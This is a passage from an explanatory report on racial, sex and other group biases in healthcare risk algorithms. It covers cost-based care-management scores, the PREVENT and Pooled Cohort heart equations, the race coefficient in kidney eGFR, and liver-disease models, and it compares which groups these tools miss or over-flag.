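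The simulation shows how large the gap was, but a better algorithm would not necessarily give Black patients 46.5% of places. The swaps only replaced White patients with Black patients, although some White patients below the cutoff were probably also sicker than some patients above it. The simulation also used patients' actual health, which an algorithm has to predict.

Comparing selection rates alone would not have revealed the bias, because Black patients accounted for 11.9% of the records but 17.7% of the automatic places. They had 58% more active chronic conditions than White patients on average, and their extra places did not make up for the difference.

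### Why accurate cost predictions understated illness

The algorithm used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and its risk score was based on that prediction.

The algorithm's cost forecasts were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so an audit of calibration against cost would have found little wrong. At the median score, care for Black patients went on to cost $5,147, compared with $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

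But Black patients were sicker than White patients whose care cost the same. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients. Among patients with the same specific conditions, the difference was $1,144.

Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes, high blood pressure and kidney disease. Patient A sees specialists regularly, and A's care cost $12,000 last year. Patient B has trouble getting time off work and misses appointments, so B's care cost $7,000. If their circumstances stay the same, a model that predicts next year's costs accurately will predict about $12,000 for A and $7,000 for B. A programme that takes everyone with predicted costs above $10,000 will give A a nurse and leave B out.

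If each additional chronic condition added $2,000 to B's costs, B would need two more to qualify. People like B who reach the cutoff are therefore sicker than people like A with the same score. The hospital's data showed this pattern by race, even though the algorithm did not use race.

Lack of insurance can't explain the lower spending, because everyone in the study was insured. The researchers suggest that poverty made it harder for some Black patients to get care, for example because of problems with transport, childcare or work. They also point to discrimination and distrust of the health system. In a trial they cite, Black patients randomly assigned to a Black primary care provider accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White provider. At the hospital, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and inpatient surgery but higher costs for emergency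 visits and dialysis, so some may have received treatment late.

### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models of their own in the same way, each to predict a different label: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospital stays), or the number of active chronic conditions. They tested the models on patients held out of the training data. For each model, the table shows how much of each outcome the top-scoring 3% of patients accounted for, and what share of those patients were Black.

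| Label | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Chronic conditions captured | Black share of top group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring group, yet captured almost the same share of avoidable costs. Care management works mainly by preventing medical crises, and it increases spending on primary care and home health services. So even a hospital that only wanted to save money would probably do better to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs, and doing so would also select more Black patients.

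The researchers contacted the developer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide. At the same risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the developer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predictions of health and cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training method. This reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions.

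Since only the label changed, the result is strong evidence that the label caused most of the bias. The study did not test whether the programme helped the newly selected patients, so it does not show that patients' health would improve. The researchers said they hoped to include the improvements in a future version of the product.

Testing different labels doesn't have to take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* describes a method, AEquity, that compared the same three kinds of label using 1,024 records, about 3% of those available.

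### The developer's reply and the doctors' decisions

UnitedHealth said the researchers had confirmed that its cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". This is true, but the objection was to using predicted cost to decide who needs care. This use was standard in the industry. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used algorithms in 2016, it judged them by how well they predicted cost.

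The company also said that hospitals should combine the score with other information, above all the doctor's knowledge of the patient, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. The hospital's enrolment records show that doctors corrected little of the bias, if any. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

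Cynthia Burghard, an industry analyst, told Fierce Healthcare that the study covered only one medical centre and asked whether the fault lay with the tool or with how the hospital used it. In its own analysis, the developer found the same bias in the scores nationwide but did not examine how other hospitals used them.

On October 25, 2019, New York's financial and health regulators called on UnitedHealth to show that Impact Pro was not discriminatory or stop using it. According to *Wyden, Booker Demand Answers on Biased Health Care Algorithms*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, he and Senator Cory Booker also wrote to two federal agencies and five large health companies to ask what they were doing about biased algorithms.

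### Keeping the cost label but changing the inputs

A later study, *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data* (2019), reports the same problem in other models trained to predict high spending from a national survey. In that study, simple statistical corrections reduced the health gap between Black and White people in the top tenth of predictions.

Researchers differ on how much a model's inputs matter. In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), Manski quotes later advice from Obermeyer and colleagues, who urge developers to focus on the label. They say an algorithm aimed at a biased proxy will be biased "regardless of the input variables you include".

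Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that the choice of inputs can still change which patients are selected when a developer has no better label than cost. They used synthetic data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released to mimic the hospital's records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128, which included current health but left out past spending, age, sex and race. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more patients who had at least three chronic conditions the following year, and more Black patients, than the larger one.

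This happens because past spending can help predict future spending even when it doesn't reflect how sick a patient is. In the invented example, Patient A's higher costs last year correctly predict higher costs next year, but A and B are equally ill. Without past costs, the model would be less likely to score A higher. But Impact Pro already excluded race, so leaving out past spending might improve it less than it improved the researchers' model.

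Even a fair list would not guarantee equal access to the programme. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* notes that enrolment also depends on whether staff can reach patients, have their trust and share a language with them. It recommends that health systems regularly compare who enrols with who needs care.

### Cost-based scores in 2025 and 2026

Cost still plays a large part in how US health systems and insurers score patients. California's Medicaid agency, the Department of Health Care Services, says in its *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025) that most traditional risk models "often focus on prior cost and utilization". The agency was presenting a replacement, so it had a reason to stress these models' weaknesses, and it does not say how many insurers use them.

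California's replacement combines ten models, five for adults and five for children. They predict outcomes such as death, hospital admission, missed care and housing insecurity. For example, they predict whether an adult who has been to hospital will go without a primary care visit for the next year. This could identify people like Patient B, whom a cost model would rate as healthy because they use few services.

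About 57% of the adults in the high-risk group later had one of the predicted outcomes, and the group included 23% of all the adults who had one. The agency wanted sensitivity in each subgroup to be within 20% of the state average, and every subgroup met this standard except one of adults and one of children. But the labels count an adult with no medical or pharmacy claims for three years as missing care, although some of these adults are healthy. As of July 2025, the agency had not decided how insurers would have to use the scores.

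Medicare also uses a cost-based score, called HCC, to adjust payments to insurers. Cost is a more natural label here because the payments have to cover what insurers spend. Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026), in *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, report that federal health programmes use HCC to adjust payments for more than 65 million people. They built a model that explained 44% of the variation in costs on a logarithmic scale, compared with 15% for HCC. It was also more accurate for Black and Hispanic people, but it placed more of them in the tenth of patients with the lowest predicted costs. The share rose from 10.1% to 15.8% for Black people and from 12.2% to 22.9% for Hispanic people.

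If those groups' costs are low because they have trouble getting care, more accurate predictions would lead Medicare to pay insurers less for covering them. Medicare Advantage, the private-insurance part of Medicare, accounts for more than $450 billion in annual spending, according to Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* (2025), which proposes two algorithms for directing more of this money to minority groups. *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment* cautions that its estimates of the disparities are probably too small, because they rely on recorded diagnoses and some illness in minority groups goes undiagnosed.

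## Which groups do diabetes, heart and kidney risk scores misjudge?

Risk scores for diabetes, heart disease and kidney disease predict illness, so they avoid the main fault of the care-management algorithm that predicted cost. They can still overestimate or underestimate risk for particular groups. US diabetes scores have either underestimated risk for Black adults or overestimated it less than for White adults, and heart scores that ignore deprivation have underestimated risk for poor people. The newest US heart equations, which leave out race, are more accurate overall than the ones they replaced, but under their strictest threshold Black adults lose more statin recommendations than any other racial group.

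### From a cohort to a prescription

To build a score, researchers recruit thousands of people without the disease, record measurements such as age, blood pressure and cholesterol, and track who develops it over the following years. A statistical model fitted to these records converts a new patient's measurements into a percentage risk.

Doctors use that percentage to decide whether to offer treatment. From 2013 until 2026, US guidelines generally recommended a statin for adults aged 40 to 75 whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke was at least 7.5%. Suppose two patients each have a true risk of 8%, but the score is a quarter too low for one patient's group and a quarter too high for the other's. They score 6% and 10%, so only the second is offered a statin. If their true risk were 6.5%, the same errors would lead the second patient to take a statin despite being below the threshold.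 Errors of this size don't change the advice for patients whose risk is far from the threshold.

A score also reflects the disease rates of its original cohort, even when it is used in other times and places. If heart attacks have become rarer since the researchers collected their data, the score will be too high for almost everyone. If the cohort included few people from some group, the score may be too high or too low for that group.

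### Three diabetes scores

Cronjé and colleagues tested the Prediabetes Risk Test, the Framingham score and ARIC, which predicts diabetes over nine years. They applied all three to six rounds of NHANES, a national health survey, from 1999 to 2010, and compared the results with national records of new diabetes.

The Framingham score, developed in a cohort that was 99% White, overestimated diabetes risk for White adults and underestimated it for Black adults. The ARIC score overestimated risk for both groups, predicting 2.31 times as many cases as occurred among White adults and 1.22 times as many among Black adults. The Prediabetes Risk Test flagged about half of all adults. It flagged a larger share of White adults than Black adults, although diabetes was more common among Black adults. The share flagged was 9.5 times the eight-year rate of new diabetes for White adults and 5.1 times the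 rate for Black adults, but these ratios exaggerate the test's error because it is also meant to detect prediabetes.

Triglycerides, a type of blood fat, may explain part of the racial difference. The Framingham and ARIC scores both count high triglycerides as a risk. In the first survey round, levels averaged 1.1 mmol/L among Black adults and 1.6 mmol/L among White adults, which would lower Black adults' scores. ARIC also adds points for Black race, but not enough to close the gap. Cronjé and colleagues recommend adding education, health literacy and other social factors.

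Age may also explain some of the gap. Black participants were about five years younger than White participants on average, and the researchers used age-adjusted national rates but apparently did not adjust the predictions. The survey also did not follow participants over time, so the study can't show how many future cases each score would have missed in either group. Few if any US clinics routinely use scores that forecast diabetes, but the Prediabetes Risk Test is used nationally. That test flags so many people that it may miss few cases in any group.

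### The 2013 heart equations

The Pooled Cohort Equations, which US doctors used from 2013 to estimate the risk of heart attack and stroke, had separate versions for Black and White men and women but none for Asian or Hispanic people. The equations were based on data from about 25,000 people in older cohorts.

Heart risk scores were too high for most patients. In Murphy, Hershey and colleagues' *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (2026), which followed 6,098 adults in six US cities, only 50% to 64% of the predicted events occurred, depending on the level of risk. Yan, Bacong and colleagues' *Performance of the American Heart Association’s PREVENT Equations* (2025) found overestimation in every racial group and every Asian and Hispanic subgroup among 298,276 patients in Northern California. *Hispanic/Latino ethnic background and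 genetic ancestry in relation to atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* (2025) found that the White and Black versions were both too high for Hispanic adults, especially those of Caribbean background.

South Asian patients may be an exception. *Performance of the pooled cohort equation in South Asians* (2022) examined 1,835 members of Kaiser Permanente in Northern California. Among those with a predicted risk below 5%, the average prediction was 1.8%, but 4.9% had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular disease. The gap was much wider among those who started a statin during the study (2.2% predicted, 7.8% observed) than among those who never took one (1.4% and 2.1%). Some may have started a statin because they had just had a heart attack, which would make the gap for statin users misleading. Yan and colleagues found overestimation in a larger group of Asian Indian patients, so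 the evidence for underestimation is weak.

Deprivation produces a more consistent error. Kimenai, Pirondini and colleagues (2022), in *Socioeconomic Deprivation*, tested the Pooled Cohort Equations, the European score SCORE2 and the Scottish score ASSIGN on 15,506 people in Scotland. Only ASSIGN includes deprivation, and the other two underestimated risk for the most deprived people and overestimated it for the least deprived. *Risk-enhancing factors and social determinants of health in risk assessment* (2024) reports that in the United States the Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk by 60% to 90% in some cohorts but underestimated it for some poorer people and racial groups.

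Britain put social factors into its main score much earlier. QRISK included neighbourhood deprivation in 2007 and ethnicity a year later, according to Wright, McCoy and colleagues' *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility* (2025). The current version, QRISK3, has both, treats Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi patients as separate groups, and adds severe mental illness as a risk factor. Including a group as an input lets a score adjust for that group's risk, but the adjustment can still be wrong, as ARIC's race term shows. It also does not ensure that the score will work in other countries. When Australian experts chose a new equation, QRISK3 met six of their eight criteria but had not been externally validated in a population like Australia's, according to *Evidence supporting the choice of a new cardiovascular risk equation for Australia* (2023).

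### PREVENT, a score without race

The American Heart Association introduced the PREVENT equations in 2023, based on data from more than three million people. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function. Its full version can also use a diabetes test, a urine test and a measure of how deprived the patient's ZIP code is. A 2026 US guideline replaced the Pooled Cohort Equations with PREVENT (Khan and Eaton, *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*).

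Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*, followed 542,848 Kaiser members in Southern California for up to ten years. The table shows the ratio of predicted to observed cardiovascular disease, including heart failure. A ratio of 1 means the prediction matched what occurred, and a ratio below 1 means the score was too low.

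| Group | Basic version | Full version |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Asian, all groups | 1.18 | 0.96 |
| Korean | 1.39 | 1.07 |
| Chinese | 1.29 | 0.99 |
| Japanese | 1.23 | 0.98 |
| Vietnamese | 1.23 | 0.97 |
| South Asian | 1.08 | 0.84 |
| Filipino | 1.06 | 0.91 |
| Other Southeast Asian | 1.04 | 0.83 |

Health datasets often group Asian people and Pacific Islanders into one category. Doing so here would have hidden the error for the 7,716 Pacific Islanders, because the basic version overestimated risk for the much larger group of 110,855 Asian patients. Pacific Islanders also had the highest rate of cardiovascular disease after adjustment for age and sex.

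The full version corrected the overestimate for most Asian groups but worsened the underestimate for White patients and Pacific Islanders. The cause is unclear. Au and colleagues suggest that missing tests may partly explain this, since more Asian than White patients lacked them, but they report that 77% of White patients had no result for the diabetes test, compared with 70% of Asian patients.

The study included no Black or Hispanic patients, but Yan and colleagues tested the basic version of PREVENT on both groups in a cohort of 361,778 people. It was accurate for Hispanic patients. For Black patients, each extra percentage point of predicted heart attack and stroke risk came with 1.21 points of observed risk, so the score underestimated risk by more in higher-risk patients. The figure was 1.08 for White patients and 0.86 for Asian patients. PREVENT's predictions still matched observed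 risk better than those of the Pooled Cohort Equations, though both scores ranked patients by risk about equally well.

Other validation studies have found that PREVENT underestimates risk for Black and deprived patients, veterans, and people with Medicaid or no insurance, according to *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026). The article's hypothesis is that this happens because of how PREVENT allows for the chance that a patient will die of something else before developing heart disease. It treats all such deaths alike, and in the data behind the equations, most were probably from cancer. Where overdoses, suicides and injuries are more common, the same allowance would make heart risk look too low.

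PREVENT also needs blood tests that many patients have not had. *The coverage gap in PREVENT* (2026) argues that results are often missing for people treated in community health centres, emergency departments and addiction programmes, and that these people include many of those whose risk the equations underestimate most. Audits also leave out patients with missing data. Yan and colleagues had to exclude 339,715 of about 755,000 otherwise eligible patients because their records lacked at least one input.

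### Who gains and loses a statin recommendation

PREVENT's estimates are much lower than the old ones. Wright and colleagues calculated both for 50,123 primary care patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, and the average ten-year risk was 3.6% with PREVENT, compared with 7.5% before. Among patients not already on a statin, keeping the 7.5% threshold would have cut the number eligible for one by 78%. Lowering the threshold to 3% would have increased the number of eligible White patients by 33% but reduced the number of eligible Black patients by 5%.

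The 2026 guideline changed both the risk equation and the treatment threshold, which are separate choices. It strongly recommends a statin at a ten-year risk of 5% or more. It weakly recommends one from 3%, and for adults aged 30 to 59 with a 30-year risk of at least 10% or fairly high cholesterol. *Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) estimates the effect using survey data on 24,199 people. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of adults who take a statin or have a recommendation for one.

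| Group | Strong recommendation only | Weaker recommendation included |
|---|---|---|
| All adults aged 30–79 | −1.6 | +11.6 |
| Black | −4.3 | +6.2 |
| White | −1.5 | +12.5 |
| Hispanic | −1.1 | +12.1 |
| Asian | −0.9 | +11.0 |
| Men | −4.0 | +11.7 |
| Women | +0.6 | +11.4 |

About 3 million fewer adults would take or qualify for a statin if only strong recommendations are counted, but about 21 million more would if weaker ones are included. Black adults fare worst by both counts, probably because the old equations raised their scores and PREVENT does not. Diao and colleagues found no meaningful differences by income, insurance or education.

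Spitz, Metlock and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, also found a large increase in statin eligibility, from 39.8% to 54.3% of adults. They describe the increase as broad, but the racial make-up of the people who gained and lost eligibility implies a rise of about 11 percentage points for Black adults and 16 for White adults. The Black figure is uncertain because only 80 people in the whole sample lost eligibility. In a third analysis, reported in the American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026), the increase was nearly 25 million adults.

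Whether Black adults are worse off depends on their true risk. The old equations overestimated it, so some of those who lose a recommendation had a true risk below 7.5%. But if PREVENT underestimates risk for Black patients, others will lose a recommendation that an accurate score would give them. If it were 20% too low, for example, a patient with a true risk of 5.5% would get a score of 4.4% and miss the new 5% threshold. The error would also add to an existing gap in treatment, since eligible Black adults are already less likely than White adults to take statins.

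Outcomes in the six-city cohort suggest that losing a recommendation is not obviously dangerous, but also that the new rules sort people near the threshold poorly. Murphy and colleagues compared the old threshold with the new 5% one. Their figures show that 4.9% of the 506 people who lost a recommendation had a heart attack or stroke within ten years, nearly the same as the 5.6% (12 of 215) among those who gained one. Murphy and colleagues did not report these outcomes by race, which would be needed to settle the question for Black adults.

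The same equations can also increase eligibility for treatment. When a 2025 guideline used PREVENT to decide who needs drugs for high blood pressure, eligibility rose slightly, mostly among older women with obesity, according to *Shifting Thresholds* (2026).

### Race and the wait for a kidney

Doctors estimate kidney function from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. The estimate, known as eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once their eGFR is 20 or lower.

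An equation published in 2009 multiplied Black patients' estimated kidney function (eGFR) by 1.159 because Black participants in the studies behind it had higher creatinine than others with the same measured kidney function. If a White patient had an eGFR of 18, a Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level would have an eGFR of 21, so only the White patient could start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant.

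Two US kidney organisations set up a task force in 2020, and in 2021 it recommended an equation for estimating kidney function without race. The national transplant network then required race-neutral estimates for new patients in June 2022, according to *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* (2024). That rule did not help Black patients already on the list, so the network also told transplant centres to correct those patients' waiting times.

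At one centre, 109 of 274 eligible Black patients gained an average of 2.7 years from the correction, and one gained 21 years, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (2026). Another 104 gained nothing because they had no record of the old blood tests needed to prove when they would have qualified, and nine had died. Patients who had seen doctors less often before their kidneys failed would probably find it harder to produce such records, so the correction may have favoured those with better access to care.

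Removing race from the equation left errors that differ between Black people and others. Inker and colleagues, who developed the 2021 equation, compared its estimates with direct measurements of kidney function and found them about 4 units too low for Black people and about 4 units too high for others. The 2009 equation's estimates had been about 4 units too high for Black people and nearly right for others. A lower estimate can bring earlier referral and transplant listing, but it can also lead a doctor to reduce the dose of a drug or withhold it. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, made the race-free estimate more accurate and reduced the difference between groups.

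### Liver disease in women

Straw and Wu (2022), in *Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, rebuilt published models that detect liver disease from blood tests. The models used the same public dataset of 583 patients from India, of whom 416 had liver disease and only 142 were women. Straw and Wu trained and tested four common types of model 100 times each, then repeated this after adding synthetic records to make the numbers of women and men equal. The table shows how much higher the false negative rate was for women than for men, in percentage points.

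| Type of model | Original data | With synthetic records |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 24 | 29 |
| Random forest | 21 | 13 |
| Naive Bayes | 19 | 20 |
| Support vector machine | 3 | −5 |

When trained on the original data, all four types of model missed a larger share of cases in women than in men. They also wrongly flagged more healthy men than healthy women, so part of the gap arose because they were more likely to flag men. But three of the four also ranked women's risk less accurately, with an AUC 3 to 7 points lower than for men, which changing the threshold would not fix.

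Including equal numbers of men and women did not reliably help, which may be because of how Straw and Wu balanced the data. Most of the added women were healthy, so the share of women with liver disease fell from 65% to 31%, while 54% of the men in the balanced data had it. A model trained on this data could associate being female with good health. Sex became one of the two most important inputs for the random forest. Straw and Wu point to biological differences, but the altered disease rates could also explain this.

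The dataset is small and no hospital had used these models on patients, so the results are a warning to developers but don't measure how many diagnoses were missed. Larger studies have found related problems. In *Developing deep learning-based strategies to predict the risk of hepatocellular carcinoma* (2023), a liver-cancer model trained on men had an AUC of 0.927 for men and 0.834 for women. A model trained on women did worse for men, and training on both sexes worked best.

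Training separate models for men and women does not always solve the problem either. In *Artificial intelligence predicts sex-specific risk of metabolic dysfunction-associated steatotic liver disease* (2026), the women's model for predicting fatty liver disease was still less accurate than the men's. The researchers suspect that it lacked risk factors specific to women, such as past pregnancies and gestational diabetes, which health records seldom contain in usable form. For heart disease, *Sex-Based Performance Disparities in Machine Learning Algorithms for Cardiac Disease Prediction* (2024) found more missed cases among women and more false alarms among men.

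### Forecasting many diseases at once

Newer AI models are designed to replace single-disease scores with one forecast. Delphi-2M, which Shmatko and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2025, was trained on the medical histories of about 400,000 UK Biobank volunteers and predicts more than 1,000 diseases. The volunteers are mostly White, and healthier and better off than the British public. The model could therefore underestimate disease among poorer patients, even if it ranks them correctly by risk. Volunteers also had to be at least about 40 to join, so the data include nobody who died younger.

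Shmatko and colleagues also tested the model on 1.9 million people in Denmark, where it worked without retraining, though less accurately. This was a demanding test of whether the model works in another health system, but finding out how well it works for Black or South Asian patients in Britain would require testing it on each of those groups.

### Should a score use race?

Including race in a medical equation can increase or reduce the treatment a patient receives. The 2013 heart equations tended to give Black patients higher risk scores because they included race, so more of them qualified for statins. The old kidney equation used race to raise its estimate of Black patients' kidney function, so they waited longer for transplants. Removing race was likely to help Black patients who needed a kidney, but it could leave some who need a statin without one.

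People who want race left out of risk scores argue that it is a social category and a poor guide to biology. Cronjé and colleagues summarize the worry that a race term could reinforce discrimination, or make doctors see an inequality as a fixed fact instead of something to change. Racial categories are also crude, and the results for Korean, Filipino and Pacific Islander patients show how inaccurate a single "Asian and Pacific Islander" term would be.

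The argument for including race is that leaving it out can make predictions worse for the people the change is meant to protect. *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* (2026) describes a model that includes race. Over three years, 35.9% of Black patients and 20.7% of White patients had a cardiovascular event. The researchers calculate that deleting the race term would lower a typical Black patient's predicted risk by about three percentage points. That would make the model less accurate, but three points is only a fifth of the 15-point gap, so the model's other inputs already account for most of the difference. Refitting the model without race, instead of just deleting the term, might reduce the loss of accuracy.

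A possible compromise is to measure the social conditions that race stands in for, but so far this has helped only a little. At Vanderbilt, adding ZIP-code deprivation lowered the average PREVENT score for other patients but not for Black patients, which narrowed the gap in eligibility without closing it. Deprivation scores also describe neighbourhoods, so they can be wrong about a poor person in a rich area. In *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* (2026), a study of 1,998 Black and White adults, unemployed people had 3.4 times the rate of cardiovascular death of others with the same PREVENT score, but adding unemployment improved the predictions only modestly.

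Better measurements of the disease itself could make race matter less. Cystatin C does this for kidney function, and a scan for calcium in the heart's arteries can do it for heart risk. In the six-city cohort, 242 people whom PREVENT had moved into a low or borderline category had a high calcium score, and 12% of them had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Their scan results would have been good reason to offer them a statin, whatever their race. But patients who already go without routine blood tests are unlikely to get a heart scan.

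## Which groups are failed most often?

Researchers have measured more failures for Black Americans than for any other group, and the harm to them is the best documented. Hispanic people, Native Americans and people in poverty also appear repeatedly in the documented cases. But this ranking depends heavily on whom researchers chose to study. They have tested health algorithms for racial gaps far more often than for gaps by disability, language or sexual orientation, and much of their data came from the United States.

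### The cases side by side

In this table, "deployed" means an audit of a tool, formula or dataset already in use, and "research" means a test of a model or method on real people's data. A group is "missed" if its scores or counts were too low for its need, and "over-flagged" if they were too high.

| Group | Kind of tool or data | Direction of error | Grade of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | Care-management score trained on cost | Missed | Deployed |
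| Black people | 2009 kidney equation | Missed | Deployed |
| Black people | PREVENT heart equations | Missed | Deployed |
| Black people | First COVID-19 hospital relief payments | Under-funded for their need | Deployed |
| Black people | Suicide-death models | Missed | Research |
| Black people | Depression models for Facebook posts | Scores barely tracked depression | Research |
| Native Americans | Race on COVID-19 death certificates | Missed | Deployed |
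| Native Americans | Suicide-attempt and suicide-death models | Missed | Research |
| Hispanic people | Targeted COVID-19 hospital relief | Under-funded | Deployed |
| Hispanic people | County COVID-19 forecasts | Larger errors | Deployed |
| Hispanic people | Emergency admission models | Missed | Research |
| Asian people | PREVENT heart equations, basic version | Over-flagged | Deployed |
| Asian restaurant owners | Customer complaints about food poisoning | Over-flagged | Research |
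| Women | Liver-disease models | Missed | Research |
| Men | Depression models based on health data | Missed | Research |
| LGBTQ people | Language models in emergency care | Over-flagged for mental-health assessment | Invented patients |
| LGBTQ pupils | School monitoring software | Over-flagged and outed | Surveys and released records |
| Older people | Tuberculosis X-ray software | Less accurate, probably over-flagged | Deployed |
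| Older people | Phone-location data | Missed | Deployed |
| People in poverty | Heart scores without deprivation | Missed | Deployed |
| People in poverty | Flu forecasts | Larger errors | Research |
| Rural residents | County COVID-19 forecasts | Larger errors | Deployed |
| People with no recorded race | Suicide-death models | Missed | Research |

The failures of the cost-based score and the kidney equation clearly affected Black patients' care. For most other groups, the evidence shows that predictions were inaccurate but does not show that this affected their care. The evidence on predicting suicide deaths among Native Americans comes from only a handful of people.

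Only two entries concern people in poverty, but they come from Scotland and Texas and cover both chronic and infectious disease. US racial categories can't explain that pattern. Only one entry concerns rural residents, and the error it reports is modest, although commentators often name them among the groups most at risk.

Which sex is failed more often depends on the tool. Models missed more liver disease in women but more depression in men. *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care* reports the opposite mental-health pattern for children, with both of its models finding a larger share of cases among boys than among girls. The better-performing model found none of the cases among Black children.

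Patients whose race or language is missing from their records are easy to overlook because nobody campaigns for them as a group. The suicide-death models missed most of the suicides among patients with no recorded race. *Evaluation of SOFA-2 Score Performance Across Demographic Subgroups* reports a similar problem with language in a severity score for intensive-care patients. The 347 patients with no recorded language had the highest death rate in the study, 23.1%, and the score underestimated it. Some may have been too ill to answer questions.

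### Why US studies of race dominate

*A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) examined 467 studies. Of these, 55.9% considered race or ethnicity, 51.6% considered sex or gender, and 30.2% considered age, while only one study considered sexual orientation.

Much of this is because researchers use data that is easy to get. Two-thirds of the studies used only public datasets, and several of the most popular are American: records from a Boston hospital, chest X-rays from Stanford and a national survey of medical spending. Researchers can compare groups only by the traits a dataset records, and these datasets record race, sex and age.

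Other countries often don't record race at all. Swedish health registries hold no data on race, ethnicity or religion, according to *Predicting Melanoma Impact on the Swedish Healthcare System from the Adult Population*, so its researchers could only compare people born in Sweden to two Swedish-born parents with everyone else. In Ontario, researchers searched primary care records for words and codes that would identify immigrants. *Comparing regular expression and machine learning approaches to predict immigrant status* reports that the search identified 5.2% of immigrants, so an auditor who relied on those records would miss almost all of them.

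Even the American evidence comes mostly from a small part of the country. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* cites a finding that 70% to 90% of the US patient cohorts used to train clinical models came from New York, California and Massachusetts. A result for Black patients may therefore be more accurate for those in Boston than for those in rural Mississippi. In some fields, few studies check how models perform for any group. *Machine Learning in Palliative Care* found that only 8 of 121 studies reported results by subgroup or tried to correct bias.

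This uneven attention alone can produce a ranking. Suppose one study in five finds a failure, whatever trait it examines. The 261 studies of race and ethnicity that Liu and colleagues counted would yield about 52 failures, while the single study of sexual orientation would probably yield none. Counting failures would then rank racial minorities as the group failed most often and sexual minorities as the group failed least often, even if the tools served both equally badly. Dividing failures by the number of studies would be fairer, but nobody knows how many studies found no gap and went unpublished.

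### Disabled people

About 16% of the world's population is disabled, yet large training datasets often omit disability, according to *Contribution of artificial intelligence research to the development of inclusive applications*. Health records and biobanks often omit it too, and rarely have a standard field for it, according to *Navigating a new era in cardiovascular disease epidemiology*. The latter article's conclusion that risk scores serve disabled people badly is an inference, since the audits it cites concern under-represented groups in general.

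The gap extends to scores in everyday use. About 14% of people with intellectual disabilities have cardiovascular disease, a higher rate than in the general population. But when Ho, Rohra and colleagues wrote *Cardiovascular risk quantification using QRISK-3 score in people with intellectual disability* (2021), they knew of no published study of QRISK-3, Britain's main heart-risk score, in this group.

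A Welsh study shows how hard such gaps are to fill. In *Equitable hospital length of stay prediction for patients with learning disabilities*, Abakasanga, Kousovista and colleagues (2025) used records of 9,618 people with learning disabilities to predict which hospital stays would last four days or more. Their model missed 22% of long stays among men and 23% among women. They compared ethnic groups within this population but did not compare it with other patients, so the study can't show whether a general model would fail people with learning disabilities. About a quarter of the patients had no recorded ethnicity, and each ethnic minority made up less than 3%.

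*AccessEval* (2025) measured the factual accuracy of language models' answers to questions that refer to nine types of disability. No single type received the least accurate answers from every model. Another language model graded the answers, so this evidence is weaker than a comparison with patients' outcomes.

### Migrants and speakers of other languages

In the best measurement for migrants, there was almost no gap in the share of cases missed. Parsons, Girwar and colleagues (2026), in *Refocusing algorithmic fairness on feature-level bias*, used the records of 112,872 primary care patients in the Netherlands to predict who would go into hospital the following year. Their main model missed 34.9% of cases among patients with a non-Western migration background and 33.3% among Dutch patients. Two other versions, one based on prescriptions and one using a more complex method, also missed a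 slightly higher share of cases in the non-Western group.

The test data included only about 420 hospitalised patients with a non-Western background, so chance could easily produce gaps this small. On some other measures, including overall accuracy, the main model did slightly better for that group. The category combines people from ten countries, which could hide a larger failure for those from one country. Admissions may also understate the needs of migrants who have trouble getting hospital care.

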